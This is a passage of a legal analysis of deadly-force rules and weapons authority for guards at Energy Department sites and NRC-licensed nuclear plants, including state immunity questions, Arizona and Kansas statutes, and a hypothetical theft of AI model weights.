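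Copying can also weaken the case for shooting. The intruder may already have sent the file to an accomplice, in which case killing the intruder would save nobody, and the guard will seldom know whether this has happened. The guard usually will not know what is on a drive either. Radiation monitors at an exit can detect plutonium, but a drive full of weights looks like any other drive. The hypothetical assumes the guard knows what the drive contains, but a rule for real guards would have to account for employees who take personal drives home against policy. If the copy is encrypted and the thief lacks the key, stopping the theft may not be urgent.

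A death would also be a less direct result of the theft. Someone would have to run the stolen model and succeed in using it to do something lethal that they could not otherwise have done. Many thieves would want the weights for money or commercial advantage. The law does not generally treat a theft as an attack just because a later buyer might misuse the goods.

Classified matter is too broad a category to justify deadly force, because it includes routine schedules as well as warhead designs. A rule covering all of it would repeat Tennessee's mistake of treating every felony alike. A defensible rule would cover only specific weights, in readable form, from a model that evidence shows would substantially help someone kill on a large scale. Even then, DOE would be relying on a prediction about software rather than on the physical properties of plutonium, and courts might well refuse to accept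 it.

### Rules that protect only life

Other federal officers may not shoot to protect property. At the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Code of Federal Regulations allows deadly force only in "exigent circumstances", when a guard reasonably believes it is necessary to protect the guard or someone on the site from an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. The regulation has no separate provision for escapes. Read literally, it does not let a guard shoot to save a driver on the public road outside, though state law on the defense of others might allow it. This text was current in July 2026.

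The Department of Justice applies a similar standard to its own officers, including FBI agents. They may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe that someone poses an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury to the officer or another person, and may not use it solely to prevent an escape. Officers should not use deadly force against someone who threatens property unless that person also endangers the officer or others close by. The department marks the rule as updated in January 2025, and AP's *What federal policy says about shooting at vehicles* (2026) described its limits on firing at vehicles as current policy in January 2026.

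An FBI agent and a DOE guard who saw the same unarmed man run off with plutonium could therefore have different instructions. To shoot, the agent would need to believe that the man himself posed an imminent danger to someone, while the guard would need only to believe that nothing else could stop him.

The table applies each policy to the versions of the AI theft described at the start, assuming that no lesser force would work and that the guard or officer is on duty at a site the policy covers.

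| | Intruder is firing at the guard | Intruder fired, dropped the gun and is running with the device | Unarmed intruder is running with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE guards | May shoot | May shoot to prevent the escape | Probably may not |
| Defense Department personnel | May shoot | Only if the escape endangers people nearby, or the device is in a protected category | Only if the device is in a protected category |
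| Petroleum Reserve guards | May shoot | Only if an imminent threat to people on the site remains | May not |
| Justice Department officers | May shoot | Only if an imminent danger to somebody remains | May not |

The middle column shows the effect of a single shot by the intruder. DOE guards may then treat him as someone who has committed a serious offense against a person. *Garner* also supports this, because the Court allowed deadly force to prevent the escape of a suspect who had threatened serious physical harm. Neither ground for using force depends on the weights. Justice Department officers may no longer be permitted to shoot once he drops the gun, unless they have reason to think he has another or is running to get one.

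### Immunity from state prosecution

A federal rule allowing a guard to shoot does not by itself stop a state from charging the guard with murder. The guard's protection is Supremacy Clause immunity, which descends from *In re Neagle* and is named for the part of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme over state law. Unlike a self-defense claim, which a jury usually decides, this immunity allows a federal judge to end the case before any jury hears it.

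*State of Oregon v. Samuel Troy Landis* (2025) sets out the test that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies when a state prosecutes a federal officer. Landis, a federal drug agent, was following a suspected fentanyl trafficker when he drove through a stop sign at about 18 miles per hour and killed a cyclist who had the right of way. Oregon charged him with criminally negligent homicide. He moved the case to federal court, where the judge found the facts undisputed and asked whether he had acted within the scope of his federal authority and whether his conduct was "necessary and proper". Conduct meets the second requirement if the officer honestly believed it was necessary and that belief was objectively reasonable, even if it was mistaken. The judge dismissed the charge, and the appeals court affirmed in December 2025 in an unpublished decision that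 does not bind later panels.

Critics think courts have stretched *Neagle*. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a public-interest law group, filed a brief for the law professor Michael Mannheimer in support of Oregon's request for a rehearing. According to the Center, Mannheimer argues that a federal court may halt a state prosecution only when the evidence could not support a conviction. Oregon later decided not to go to the Supreme Court. According to the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes, the local prosecutor's office feared a ruling that would make future cases harder.

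In *Drury v. Lewis* (1906), the old case closest to property protection, the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania proceed with a murder case against two soldiers who had killed a suspected copper thief at a federal arsenal, allegedly after he surrendered, according to a column carried by ArcaMax. If he had surrendered, the soldiers did not need to shoot him to protect federal property. A DOE guard would face the same difficulty if he shot a plutonium thief who had put down the container and raised his hands.

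States and the federal government fought over the doctrine throughout 2026, mostly because of immigration enforcement. In November a federal judge blocked parts of a Connecticut law that would have let a state official investigate and prosecute federal agents, according to Connecticut Public's *Federal judge blocks CT law that sought to regulate ICE agents* (2026). The judge wrote that officers are immune when they act within the scope of their federal authority. His wording sounds broader than the Ninth Circuit's test, but he was ruling on a law aimed at federal officers, and his injunction lasts only while the suit continues.

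Ordinary criminal laws, such as those against murder and assault, are a different matter. In *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents*, Silverman (2026) reported that Minnesota prosecutors had charged two immigration officers with assault, one for pointing a gun at two people on a highway and the other for firing through the front door of a home. The first officer had moved his case to federal court, where his lawyers planned to claim immunity. As of late November 2026, no court had ruled on that claim.

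For a DOE guard, section 1047.7 would be important evidence on both parts of the Ninth Circuit's test. It gives a guard federal authority to shoot a fleeing plutonium thief after a warning, but not to shoot the unarmed thief of classified weights. In the second case, a prosecutor would argue that the regulation's word "only" put the shot outside the guard's authority. The argument might fail, since courts have given officers considerable latitude and a breach of agency rules does not automatically end immunity. If it succeeded, the guard would have to rely on state law for a defense, and state law seldom allows anyone to kill to protect property.

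### Contractors' guards

Whether this immunity protects a contractor's guard is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit stated its test in terms of "the federal officer's authority", but Landis was a government employee, so the court had no reason to consider contractors. *Neagle* is stronger support for the guard, because the Court asked whether the law of the United States authorized the act. Section 161k expressly provides for arming contractors' employees, and part 1047 applies the same deadly-force rule to them as to federal officers. It would be odd for the federal government to tell both to defend a warhead and then leave only the contractor's guard exposed to a murder charge for doing so.

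A state would answer that a company's employees do not become federal officers by working under a federal contract, and that contractors generally have to obey state law. Courts do distinguish contractors from federal officers when states try to regulate them. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Ninth Circuit Blocks California’s ICE ID Law*, a commentary from a group that favors lower immigration, describes an April 2026 ruling in which the court strictly applied the Supremacy Clause because the California law governed federal officers and not contractors. That case concerned identification, so it is of little help in predicting how a court would treat a killing that a federal rule specifically permitted.

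The guard could probably at least have a federal judge decide the question, since the statute that lets federal officers move state prosecutions into federal court also covers people "acting under" them. Moving the case does not guarantee immunity. If the prosecution proceeds, the trial typically takes place in federal court too, according to Lawfare.

Immunity would not settle whether anyone owes damages either. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), which arose from an FBI raid on the wrong house, the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives the government no defense to suits under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for certain wrongs by its employees. The act does not cover contractors, so the family of someone shot by a contractor's guard would ordinarily sue the guard and the security company.

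## Weapons for guards at licensed nuclear plants

Guards at commercial power reactors usually work for the company that holds the plant's NRC license (the licensee) or for a security firm it hires, whereas contractor guards at nuclear weapons sites carry rifles on behalf of the United States. Section 161k does not cover reactor guards, so by default they are subject to the same gun laws as any other private person in their state, even though they may have to defend the plant against an armed attack.

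Since May 1986, a federal ban (18 U.S.C. 922(o)) has barred private people and companies from acquiring new machine guns. The ban exempts weapons held by the United States or a state, or under the authority of either, so the Department of Energy can give machine guns to its contractors' guards. An NRC license to run a reactor does not bring a company's guards within that exemption.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires certain weapons to be registered and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to approve transfers in advance. It covers machine guns, as well as rifles with barrels under 16 inches and shotguns with barrels under 18 inches, which are easier to handle in corridors and stairwells. Some states also ban magazines above a set capacity and certain semiautomatic rifles, which they call assault weapons.

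State weapons bans can cause problems for a plant even if its licensee does not want machine guns. The NRC approves a protective strategy for each plant, and that strategy depends on particular weapons. If the state then bans the guards' rifles, the licensee must either break state law or weaken a defense that its license requires.

### What section 161A overrides

Congress dealt with this problem in the Energy Policy Act, which became law on August 8, 2005. The act added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act and let the NRC authorize licensees' guards to have and use weapons despite the following laws.

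| Law that the NRC may set aside | What the law restricts |
|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 922(o) | Possession and transfer of machine guns |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(4) | Taking machine guns and short-barreled guns across state lines |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(5) | Transfers of guns between unlicensed people in different states |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(2) and (b)(4) | Dealers' sales that would break state law, and their sales of machine guns and short-barreled guns |
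| 18 U.S.C. 925(d)(3) and 26 U.S.C. 5844 | Imports of guns |
| State and local law | Transfer, receipt, possession, transportation, importation or use of the listed guns, ammunition and magazines |

This list includes only one part of the National Firearms Act, its import restriction. The Act's requirements for registration and ATF approval of transfers still apply, so a licensee with the NRC's permission to buy a machine gun also needs ATF to approve the transfer.

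A state weapons ban binds a licensee until the NRC authorizes the licensee's guards to disregard it. Under section 161A in the U.S. Code, the NRC must first find that the authorization is necessary for the guards' official duties. The guards must have completed the required training, and they may use the authority only while on duty and protecting something the statute covers. The authority can extend to a security firm's employees as well as the licensee's own.

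The statute covers facilities that the NRC has designated and "radioactive material or other property" that a licensee owns or possesses, if the NRC finds the property significant to the common defense and security or to public health and safety. The statute does not expressly limit "other property" to nuclear goods, so a reactor operator that also stored an AI model's weights could argue that they qualify. It would have to connect protecting the weights with "the duties of the Commission", which are about nuclear materials and facilities. An AI company without an NRC license could not make this argument.

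Section 161A overrides laws that ban certain weapons, but not laws that bar certain people from having guns. The NRC's *Preemption Authority, Enhanced Weapons Authority, and Firearms Background Checks* (2022), a staff guide to the rules, gives the example of a guard with a misdemeanor drug conviction from 25 years ago. In a state that bars anyone with such a conviction from having any gun, the guard could carry none at a plant. The guard could carry a rifle but no pistol in a state that bars them only from having handguns, and any authorized weapon in a state with no such rule. The state limits would apply even if the NRC had approved the guard's employer.

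According to the NRC, section 161A does not let licensees have rifled guns larger than .50 caliber, restricted armor-piercing ammunition, explosives, hand grenades or certain flash-bang devices. It also does not override the federal law on guns near schools. Guards who escort shipments of spent fuel with machine guns or short-barreled guns must keep them loaded and ready, except where the law on guns near schools forbids it.

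### Applying for permission

The NRC has designated the same four classes for both forms of authority it offers: operating and closed power reactors, facilities with large quantities of weapons-usable nuclear material, spent fuel storage installations, and spent fuel shipments. The weapons-usable material must also be below a set radiation level. Highly radioactive material is hard to steal because it endangers anyone who handles it.

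"Stand-alone preemption authority" lets guards keep or obtain guns and magazines that state or local law would otherwise forbid, but not machine guns or short-barreled guns. A licensee that wants machine guns or short-barreled guns, which the NRC calls "enhanced weapons", needs "combined preemption authority and enhanced weapons authority".

Applying for either is voluntary, but the licensee must show a need. The NRC expects most applicants to show that state or local law denies them firearms that their approved strategy requires. A licensee can instead argue that permits or registration impose a substantial burden, though the NRC's staff thinks they typically do not. In the staff's examples, a plant has a reason to apply for stand-alone authority if its state has just banned its semiautomatic rifles, but not if the state allows them. A plant could also apply if its state's limit on monthly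 pistol purchases keeps it from replacing its old pistols quickly enough.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws* (10 CFR 73.15), a licensee applying for stand-alone authority must identify what its guards will protect, explain why it wants the authority, describe how it will check the guards' backgrounds and disclose whether they already use the weapons. It may begin the checks only after the NRC accepts the application for review. Before the NRC approves the application, the licensee must confirm that enough guards have passed the checks to meet its minimum staffing and that it has trained them on what would disqualify them from having a gun.

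Enhanced weapons require a license amendment. The licensee must specify the number, type and caliber of the weapons, revise its security and training plans, and explain how the guards will use the weapons in an attack. It must also submit a safety assessment for each type of weapon that covers where bullets might land outside the site.

Two commenters on the proposed rule wanted the assessment to cover only accidental shots, arguing that guards would fire deliberately only during an attack. The NRC refused, reasoning that the hazards of deliberate fire, especially from fixed positions, are reasonably predictable and that licensees can reduce them in advance. One way is to limit how far a mounted machine gun can turn or tilt. The staff also advises licensees to consult the Federal Aviation Administration if bullets might rise more than 1,000 feet above the ground.

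If the NRC approves, the licensee gives the approval letter to the gun dealer, who sends it to ATF with a request to transfer the weapons. ATF will approve only the number and kinds of weapons the letter allows. The licensee must register the weapons in its own name, not its security contractor's, so a contractor that loses the guard contract has no claim to the machine guns. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the licensee must count the weapons every month and check every serial number once a year. Guards may take them off the site only for training, repair or escorting shipments, and an authorized employee of the licensee must accompany any contractor's guards who do so.

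Section 161A lets the NRC override the federal limit on taking these weapons across state lines, but the NRC has chosen to keep requiring licensees to get ATF's written approval first.

### Checking the guards

Section 161A requires a fingerprint-based background check by the Attorney General for anyone who receives or uses a weapon under the NRC's authorization. The FBI carries out the check by comparing the fingerprints with its records and using the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which gun dealers use to check their customers.

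*Firearms background checks for armed security personnel* (10 CFR 73.17) extends the checks to instructors, armorers and anyone with access to the armory. A licensee that seeks permission for even one banned rifle must also check guards who use only ordinary pistols and shotguns. Licensees that do not apply for such permission have no duty to run these particular checks.

The FBI answers a background check with "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". "Delayed" means only that the FBI needs more information, but the licensee must still take the guard off armed duty without delay, as it would after a denial. A commenter argued that this could unfairly punish guards who were still gathering documents. The NRC replied that the Justice Department had asked for such a restriction on guards with machine guns, and that delays and denials had been rare in seven years of checks. Guards already working may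 stay armed while they await their first result.

Licensees must repeat the check at least every five years, and sooner if a guard returns after more than a week away. A guard who comes back from temporary military service does not need a new one. A licensee may rely on a check from the previous twelve months if it can verify the result in an industry database and the check covered the right state.

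### Eighteen years from act to rule

Section 161A could not take effect until the NRC issued guidelines that the Attorney General had approved, which took four years. The NRC proposed rules to carry out the section in October 2006, as part of a larger revision of reactor security, but left them out of the final version in March 2009 because the guidelines were unfinished. It published the guidelines on September 11, 2009, and proposed new rules in February 2011 (NRC, 2023).

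The 2009 guidelines required background checks at every facility in a designated class, even if the licensee did not want special weapons. NRC staff later concluded that this cost licensees money without serving a relevant security purpose. In 2014, the NRC and the Attorney General limited the checks to licensees that applied for special weapons, and the NRC revised its proposed rules to match in 2015.

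Ten licensees at eight sites asked for stand-alone authority before the NRC issued its final rule. On June 14, 2013, the NRC issued an order that designated them as an interim class and let them apply. Two licensees at one site later withdrew. The NRC approved BWXT Nuclear Operations Group in September 2015 and the other seven licensees, at six sites, in January 2016. Those six sites were Indian Point, FitzPatrick, Nine Mile Point and Ginna in New York, and Diablo Canyon and San Onofre in California. Both states restrict semiautomatic rifles and large magazines, so these locations fit the purpose of stand-alone authority.

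The NRC published the final rule in March 2023, and it took effect on April 13. The rule covered more than the NRC's 2011 proposal, which applied to reactors and facilities with large quantities of weapons-usable material. In 2013 the NRC proposed adding spent fuel stored at reactor sites, and a commenter then urged it to include separate storage sites and shipments. Two companies were seeking licenses for central storage sites, and each expected 3,000 to 4,000 shipments. The NRC agreed that the fuel was the same material wherever it was, and included both the separate sites and the shipments in the final rule.

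Licensees that already had authority under an order did not need to reapply. They had until January 8, 2024, to comply with the new rule, and the NRC withdrew the old orders on that date.

In 2015, the NRC began planning another rulemaking to cover spent fuel storage and transport. The NRC (2026) ended it in a notice on February 25, 2026, without issuing a final rule. *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency cited licensees' lack of interest in enhanced weapons. The same notice ended two other rulemakings, partly because a presidential order on reforming the NRC had changed the agency's priorities. The decision did not cancel the 2023 rule, which had already made spent fuel storage and transport eligible.

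The NRC also said that it may grant enhanced weapons authority by order or license condition if it receives a license application for a class of facility that is not yet eligible. A new kind of nuclear facility would still need an NRC license, but it would not have to wait for another rulemaking.

### How many licensees have the authority

The NRC's 2023 count of eight licensees at seven sites is the most reliable figure for stand-alone authority, but it covers approvals from 2015 and 2016. Other licensees may have applied since the rule took effect, and a licensee may give up its authority. Indian Point and San Onofre no longer generate electricity, although closed reactors remain eligible.

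In *Information Collection* (2026), a notice of March 25, the NRC sought permission to keep using the form on which guards provide their details for the background check. PolicyRisk's *NRC Refreshes Gun Checks for Nuclear Site Security Guards* reports that the NRC estimated six respondents and about 360 responses a year. This more recent figure suggests that only a handful of licensees use section 161A, but it is a forecast of paperwork and does not establish that six licensees hold the authority.

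Probably almost no licensees, if any, have enhanced weapons. The eight approvals were all for stand-alone authority, and three years after the 2023 rule allowed licensees to seek machine guns, the NRC cited a lack of interest in them. Licensees may have concluded that semiautomatic rifles are good enough, or that machine guns are not worth the license amendment, safety assessments and monthly counts.

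A count of approvals under section 161A would leave out licensees that already had machine guns or separate legal authority to obtain them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that operates reactors, told the NRC that federal law already let it obtain and use enhanced weapons. The NRC agreed that a licensee with such authority need not apply under section 161A. It also referred to other licensees that already possessed machine guns, without naming them.

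### Whether "use" includes shooting someone

Section 161A lets the NRC authorize guards to "use" weapons despite any state law that prohibits their "use". Shooting an intruder is a use of a gun, and state homicide law prohibits many such shootings. A guard charged with murder might therefore argue that the NRC's authorization displaced the state's rules on deadly force as well as its ban on the weapon.

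The wording gives this argument some support. Congress had already listed possession and transportation, so "use" should mean something more. Guards also have weapons so that they can fire them if necessary, and an authorization that let a state punish every shot would defeat that purpose.

But the word "use" in Section 161A would still have an effect if the section left homicide law in place. A state might make it a crime to fire a machine gun, or a town might forbid anyone to discharge a firearm within its limits, and Section 161A would let the NRC exempt guards from such laws. A murder statute prohibits unlawful killing by any means, whether a guard uses a rifle, a baton or a truck, so it is not naturally described as a law that prohibits the use of a rifle.

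The other laws on the list also suggest that section 161A leaves state law on deadly force intact, since every federal provision it overrides regulates the sale, movement, possession or import of weapons. The section sets no standard for when a guard may shoot. If it displaced state law on that question, it would put nothing in its place, and a guard might claim that shooting a harmless trespasser was lawful because the NRC had approved the gun. Courts are reluctant to assume that Congress displaced a state's basic criminal law without saying so clearly, and here the only basis for that reading would be a single word in a list about guns.

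The broad reading would also produce odd differences between plants. A licensee generally gets stand-alone authority only if state or local law obstructs its choice of weapons. Guards in a state that bans large magazines could therefore be exempt from that state's homicide law, while guards in a state with permissive gun laws would remain subject to theirs. Congress had no evident reason to make a guard's liability for killing someone depend on the state's magazine rules.

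Some state offenses fall between the two kinds of law. A statute against recklessly firing a gun near a public road, for example, mentions the use of a gun, but its purpose is to protect bystanders from careless shooting, whatever the weapon. A guard prosecuted under it would have a better argument than in a murder case, but a court would probably ask whether the state was punishing the guard for using a forbidden weapon or for using a permitted one dangerously. Only the first clearly conflicts with the NRC's authorization.

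The NRC has not directly ruled on the meaning of "use", but its statements fit the narrower reading. A commenter on the 2011 proposal asked for a further rule on deadly force, especially at facilities with weapons-grade material, arguing that licensees' guards, unlike DOE's, have only ambiguous authority to protect it. The NRC answered that the subject was outside the scope of the rulemaking and that its regulations already required licensees to train armed guards on the applicable state requirements for deadly force. That training would make little sense if an approval under section 161A removed those requirements.

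In its guide, the NRC advises licensees to train guards in deadly force under "applicable State or Federal law" and to cover machine guns in the same way as the guards' existing weapons. Guards already trained in the use of force need not repeat that training when they receive enhanced weapons. The 2023 rule also leaves the use of force to other NRC regulations. A court would not have to adopt the agency's view, but a guard who relied on the broader reading would contradict the training the NRC requires.

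If a guard at an authorized New York plant kills an attacker with a rifle that state law bans, the state should therefore be unable to convict the guard for possessing or firing that kind of rifle. It could still prosecute the guard for the killing, and the guard would need to justify it.

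## Deadly force at licensed nuclear plants

The NRC requires power reactor operators to keep guards on site who can defeat an armed attack, but state law governs when those guards may use deadly force. This is true even when guards have permission under section 161A to carry a rifle that the state bans. Arizona and Kansas have special rules on the use of force by nuclear guards, which narrow the gap between what the NRC expects of guards and what ordinary self-defense law allows.

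### The duty to stop an attack

Paragraph (k) of *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55) requires the licensee to have trained and equipped people on hand at all times who can "interdict and neutralize" attackers, meaning intercept them on the way to their target and stop them. These responders must be able to defend against any attack up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attack a plant has to withstand, and must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel.

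A licensee must keep at least ten armed responders available at every hour inside the protected area, the fenced inner part of the site, and may not give them other duties that could interfere with their response. It therefore has to employ several times that number. It must also work out how many responders its own strategy needs, which may be more than ten, record the number in its security plans, and have a way to replace responders who become unavailable. It may reinforce them with armed security officers.

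When an alarm sounds, the licensee must begin its own response and notify the police. It must also keep agreements with police agencies "to the extent practicable", with estimates of how quickly officers could arrive. Under the present rule the police are reinforcements, and the licensee must be able to defend the plant until they arrive.

These requirements date from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which took effect in May 2009 and gave existing plants until March 31, 2010, to comply.

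### What the guards learn about shooting

Paragraph (k)(3) of the same rule addresses deadly force through a training requirement. The licensee must train each armed guard to prevent or impede sabotage by "using force sufficient to counter the force directed at that person". This includes deadly force when the guard reasonably believes it necessary in self-defense or the defense of others, or in other circumstances that state or federal law authorizes.

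Unlike the DOE regulation on deadly force, paragraph (k)(3) only specifies what the licensee must teach its guards. It gives them no new justification for using deadly force, and it ties a guard's level of force to the force an attacker directs at that guard. A guard who uses deadly force for any purpose other than self-defense or the defense of others needs authority under another law.

Suppose a man has cut through the fence at night and is hitting a cooling pump with a sledgehammer. He has no gun, nobody is near him, and he ignores the guards' shouts. Ten responders could normally overpower him. But if a guard has a clear shot through a locked grille and no time to get around it, paragraph (k)(3) is little help, because the man is directing force at a machine rather than a person.

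The guard's best argument would be that he was defending other people, since a wrecked reactor could spread radiation over a wide area. This argument is serious, but reactors have backup systems, so the NRC makes licensees identify "target sets", groups of equipment that attackers would have to disable together to cause a disaster. Disabling one pump might not complete a set. Even if it did, the fuel would take time to overheat, so the danger might not count as imminent under a definition like California's.

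The guard could answer that he did not know what other equipment the intruder had already wrecked, and that this was the last chance to prevent the harm. The same reasoning supports shooting a plutonium thief. A jury might well accept the guard's defense, especially if the pump turned out to be the last one working. But guards have to decide in seconds whether to fire, and this defense depends on engineering facts they may not learn until afterwards.

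The gap is much narrower when the attackers have guns, because armed intruders give guards good reason to fear for the workers inside even before anyone fires. Insiders are a harder case. An employee with a valid badge who closes the wrong valves may never trespass or threaten anyone, and a guard may not recognize the act as sabotage. The NRC relies mostly on other measures against insiders: background checks, continued monitoring of staff, patrols that look for tampering, and, after a credible threat, a rule that nobody may be alone in a vital area such as the control room.

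The law also places the two risks on different people, since a licensee must answer to the NRC if its guards hold their fire and lose the pump, while a guard who fires must answer to the local prosecutor. A company that trains its guards to satisfy the NRC without considering how the local prosecutor would treat a shooting leaves them with a legal risk that the NRC's rule does not remove.

Paragraph (k)(3) includes any additional circumstances in which state law authorizes deadly force, so a plant that wants broader authority for its guards can seek it from the state legislature.

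### Arizona's two levels of force

The Arizona Legislature's *Use of force; armed nuclear security guards* (section 13-4903) applies at commercial nuclear stations such as Palo Verde, west of Phoenix, including their structures and fenced yards. It separates offenses that justify physical force from those that justify deadly force.

In Arizona, a guard may use physical force when he or she reasonably believes it necessary to prevent or end certain kinds of criminal damage, a weapons offense, or trespass on the station, which is a separate offense under section 13-4902. A guard may therefore tackle an intruder who has only climbed the fence.

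Deadly force requires a reasonable belief that it is necessary to defend someone against the use or imminent use of deadly force, or to prevent one of these crimes:

- murder, manslaughter or the more serious forms of aggravated assault
- kidnapping or armed robbery
- first-degree or second-degree burglary
- arson of a structure or property, whether or not anyone is inside
- an act of terrorism

Under the second ground, a guard need not believe that anyone is in imminent danger if the crime is on the list. The statute applies despite Arizona's general provisions on self-defense and the defense of property. Since Arizona's arson offense covers explosions as well as fires, a guard may shoot a person who is attaching a bomb to an empty pump house if lesser force will not stop the person.

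Arizona's list of crimes that justify deadly force does not include criminal damage, so a guard facing the man with the sledgehammer would have a problem there too. The guard would probably have to rely on burglary. Breaking into a building that is not a home is normally third-degree burglary in Arizona, which does not justify deadly force under this statute. If the intruder knowingly has explosives, a deadly weapon or a dangerous instrument, it becomes first-degree burglary, which does. A sledgehammer can be a dangerous instrument, but that depends on how someone uses it or threatens to use it, and this man is hitting a pump. The terrorism ground might cover an armed attempt to wreck the plant, but it is less likely to cover him.

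Arizona law lets a guard threaten physical or deadly force earlier than he or she may use it. A threat is allowed when a reasonable guard would believe it necessary to protect people against another person's "potential" use of force. A guard who sees a stranger reach into a bag near the reactor building could therefore order him to stop at gunpoint, although shooting him at that stage could be a crime. Because the threat must be made to protect people, this provision does not clearly cover a threat made only to save equipment.

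### Detention and lawsuits in Arizona

The Arizona Legislature's *Detention authority; armed nuclear security guards* (section 13-4904) lets a guard detain a person whom the guard reasonably believes has committed, or tried to commit, any offense on either of these two lists. The guard must detain the person in order to summon a police officer, and the manner and length of the detention must be reasonable. A guard may detain a trespasser under this power without deciding whether the state's citizen's arrest law applies.

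This section lets a guard detain a trespasser "in or on" the station, its structures and its fenced yards, but not on the highway once the trespasser has gotten back over the fence. A DOE contractor's guard has somewhat more freedom, because section 161k allows an arrest during direct flight from the area of the offense.

Arizona also makes a guard's reasonable belief, even if mistaken, a defense to criminal charges and civil suits for false arrest, unlawful imprisonment or wrongful detention. A guard who detains a lost hiker he reasonably took for a saboteur should therefore win such a case.

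Arizona gives a guard immunity from civil suits over force that the state's chapter on nuclear guards justifies. The family of someone killed can still sue by arguing that the guard's belief that force was necessary was unreasonable. The provision names only the guard, so the plant's owner and any security contractor would have to defend themselves on other grounds, such as arguing that they cannot be liable for an employee's lawful act.

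### What Kansas does differently

Kansas, where the Wolf Creek plant is, enacted a similar law in 2006 and amended it in 2011. Section 66-2304 of the Kansas Statutes, *Nuclear security guard; use of force; use of deadly force, when* (2023), has the same two levels of force and nearly the same wording on threats. It also allows only the lower level against criminal damage and trespass. But the two states' lists refer to different criminal codes, which changes the result in the sledgehammer case.

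Kansas allows deadly force to prevent aggravated burglary, which in that state means burglary of a building with a person inside, whether or not the intruder is armed. The buildings of an operating reactor often have people in them at night, so an unarmed man who breaks into an occupied one to destroy expensive equipment probably commits aggravated burglary. A guard who reasonably believes that only a shot will prevent the crime then has a defense that a guard in Arizona may lack. Kansas does not, however, list terrorism among the crimes that deadly force may be used to prevent.

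The table compares the two laws with a rule that allows deadly force only against an imminent danger to life. It assumes the guard reasonably believes that less force than shown would not work.

| What the intruder is doing | Self-defense rule alone | Arizona | Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the fence, unarmed | No deadly force | Physical force | Physical force |
| Smashing a pump with a hammer in an occupied building | No deadly force unless the damage puts people in imminent danger | Physical force; deadly force is doubtful | Probably deadly force |
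| Fixing a bomb to a pump with nobody nearby | Depends on how soon people would be in danger | Deadly force | Deadly force |
| Firing at a guard | Deadly force | Deadly force | Deadly force |
| Running away unarmed after doing the damage | No deadly force | No deadly force | No deadly force |

The last row follows from the word "prevent". Both statutes allow physical force to "prevent or terminate" the lesser offenses, but allow deadly force on the second ground only to "prevent" the serious ones. That ground therefore no longer applies once the crime is over, and neither section has an escape provision like DOE's. A prosecutor might go further and argue that a burglary is complete as soon as the burglar enters. The guard could reply that burglary in both states includes remaining in the building unlawfully, so it continues until the intruder leaves.

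The lack of an escape provision matters little at a reactor, where the main concern is sabotage. It would matter a good deal if someone copied these statutes for a site that holds AI models, because the main concern there is theft.

The Kansas Statutes also give more protection against lawsuits, with immunity for the guard, the guard's employer and the owner of the plant for any conduct by the guard that the act justifies. A security contractor at Wolf Creek could invoke the statute directly if a family sued over a justified shooting. The immunity might not cover a suit over poor hiring or training, because the family would argue that it was suing over the company's own conduct. The company would answer that the only injury came from a lawful shot.

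In a state with no statute on force by nuclear plant guards, the guards have the same legal defenses as anyone else. Some states' general law allows deadly force to prevent crimes such as arson or burglary, so guards there may be allowed to shoot in situations other than self-defense even without a nuclear statute. A company with plants in several states has to train the guards at each plant on that state's rules, even though the NRC expects all of them to defeat the same attack.

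### The proposal to rely on police

On June 23, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules that would remove the minimum of ten armed responders. Each licensee would instead determine how many its strategy requires. A licensee could also rely partly on the police or other armed responders based off site, or entirely on them with the agency's prior approval.

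A licensee that chose this option would still have to show that its defenses could defeat the design basis threat. Its barriers would have to delay attackers long enough for the police to arrive, and no single failure could be allowed to leave the plant without a way to stop them. The licensee would also have to plan for times when the police were unavailable, give them information about the site and offer them periodic training. The police would not have to meet the licensee's training and qualification standards, but they would have to be part of its performance evaluations.

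Some reactors might not need armed guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would exempt a plant from nearly all of section 73.55 if its owner could show, without counting on guards, alarms or operator action, that no attack within the design basis threat could cause a radiation release above set limits. The agency expects the new alternatives to suit mainly designs cooled by something other than ordinary water, which cools nearly all American power reactors now. Existing plants could keep their present security programs.

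The guards who remained would train less often. Plants now run four tactical drills a year, and every member of each shift takes part in a full mock attack every year. The proposal would cut the drills to two a year and require each person to take part in a mock attack once every three years. Each plant would still have to hold at least one mock attack a year.

The proposed paragraph (k) also omits the sentence in current (k)(3) about self-defense and the defense of others. The proposed training appendix requires licensees to instruct armed guards on deadly force "as authorized by applicable State law", without mentioning federal law. These changes would probably not affect when a guard may shoot, because (k)(3) never gave guards independent authority to use deadly force. They would make it even clearer that guards depend on state law for that authority.

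### Arguments over the change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changes to its security requirements in response to a May 2025 executive order, which directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor security and respond to credible risks. The NRC argues that detailed requirements suit older plants, whose designers did not plan for modern security, and that new designs can build in protection that used to depend on guards. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, claimed that the changes would remove burdens "without compromising security".

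The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the proposed package would produce net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of them for the industry. The estimate covers changes to drug testing, spent fuel storage and other matters, so it does not show how much the plants would save on guards. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls the package an "omnibus" overhaul because of its breadth.

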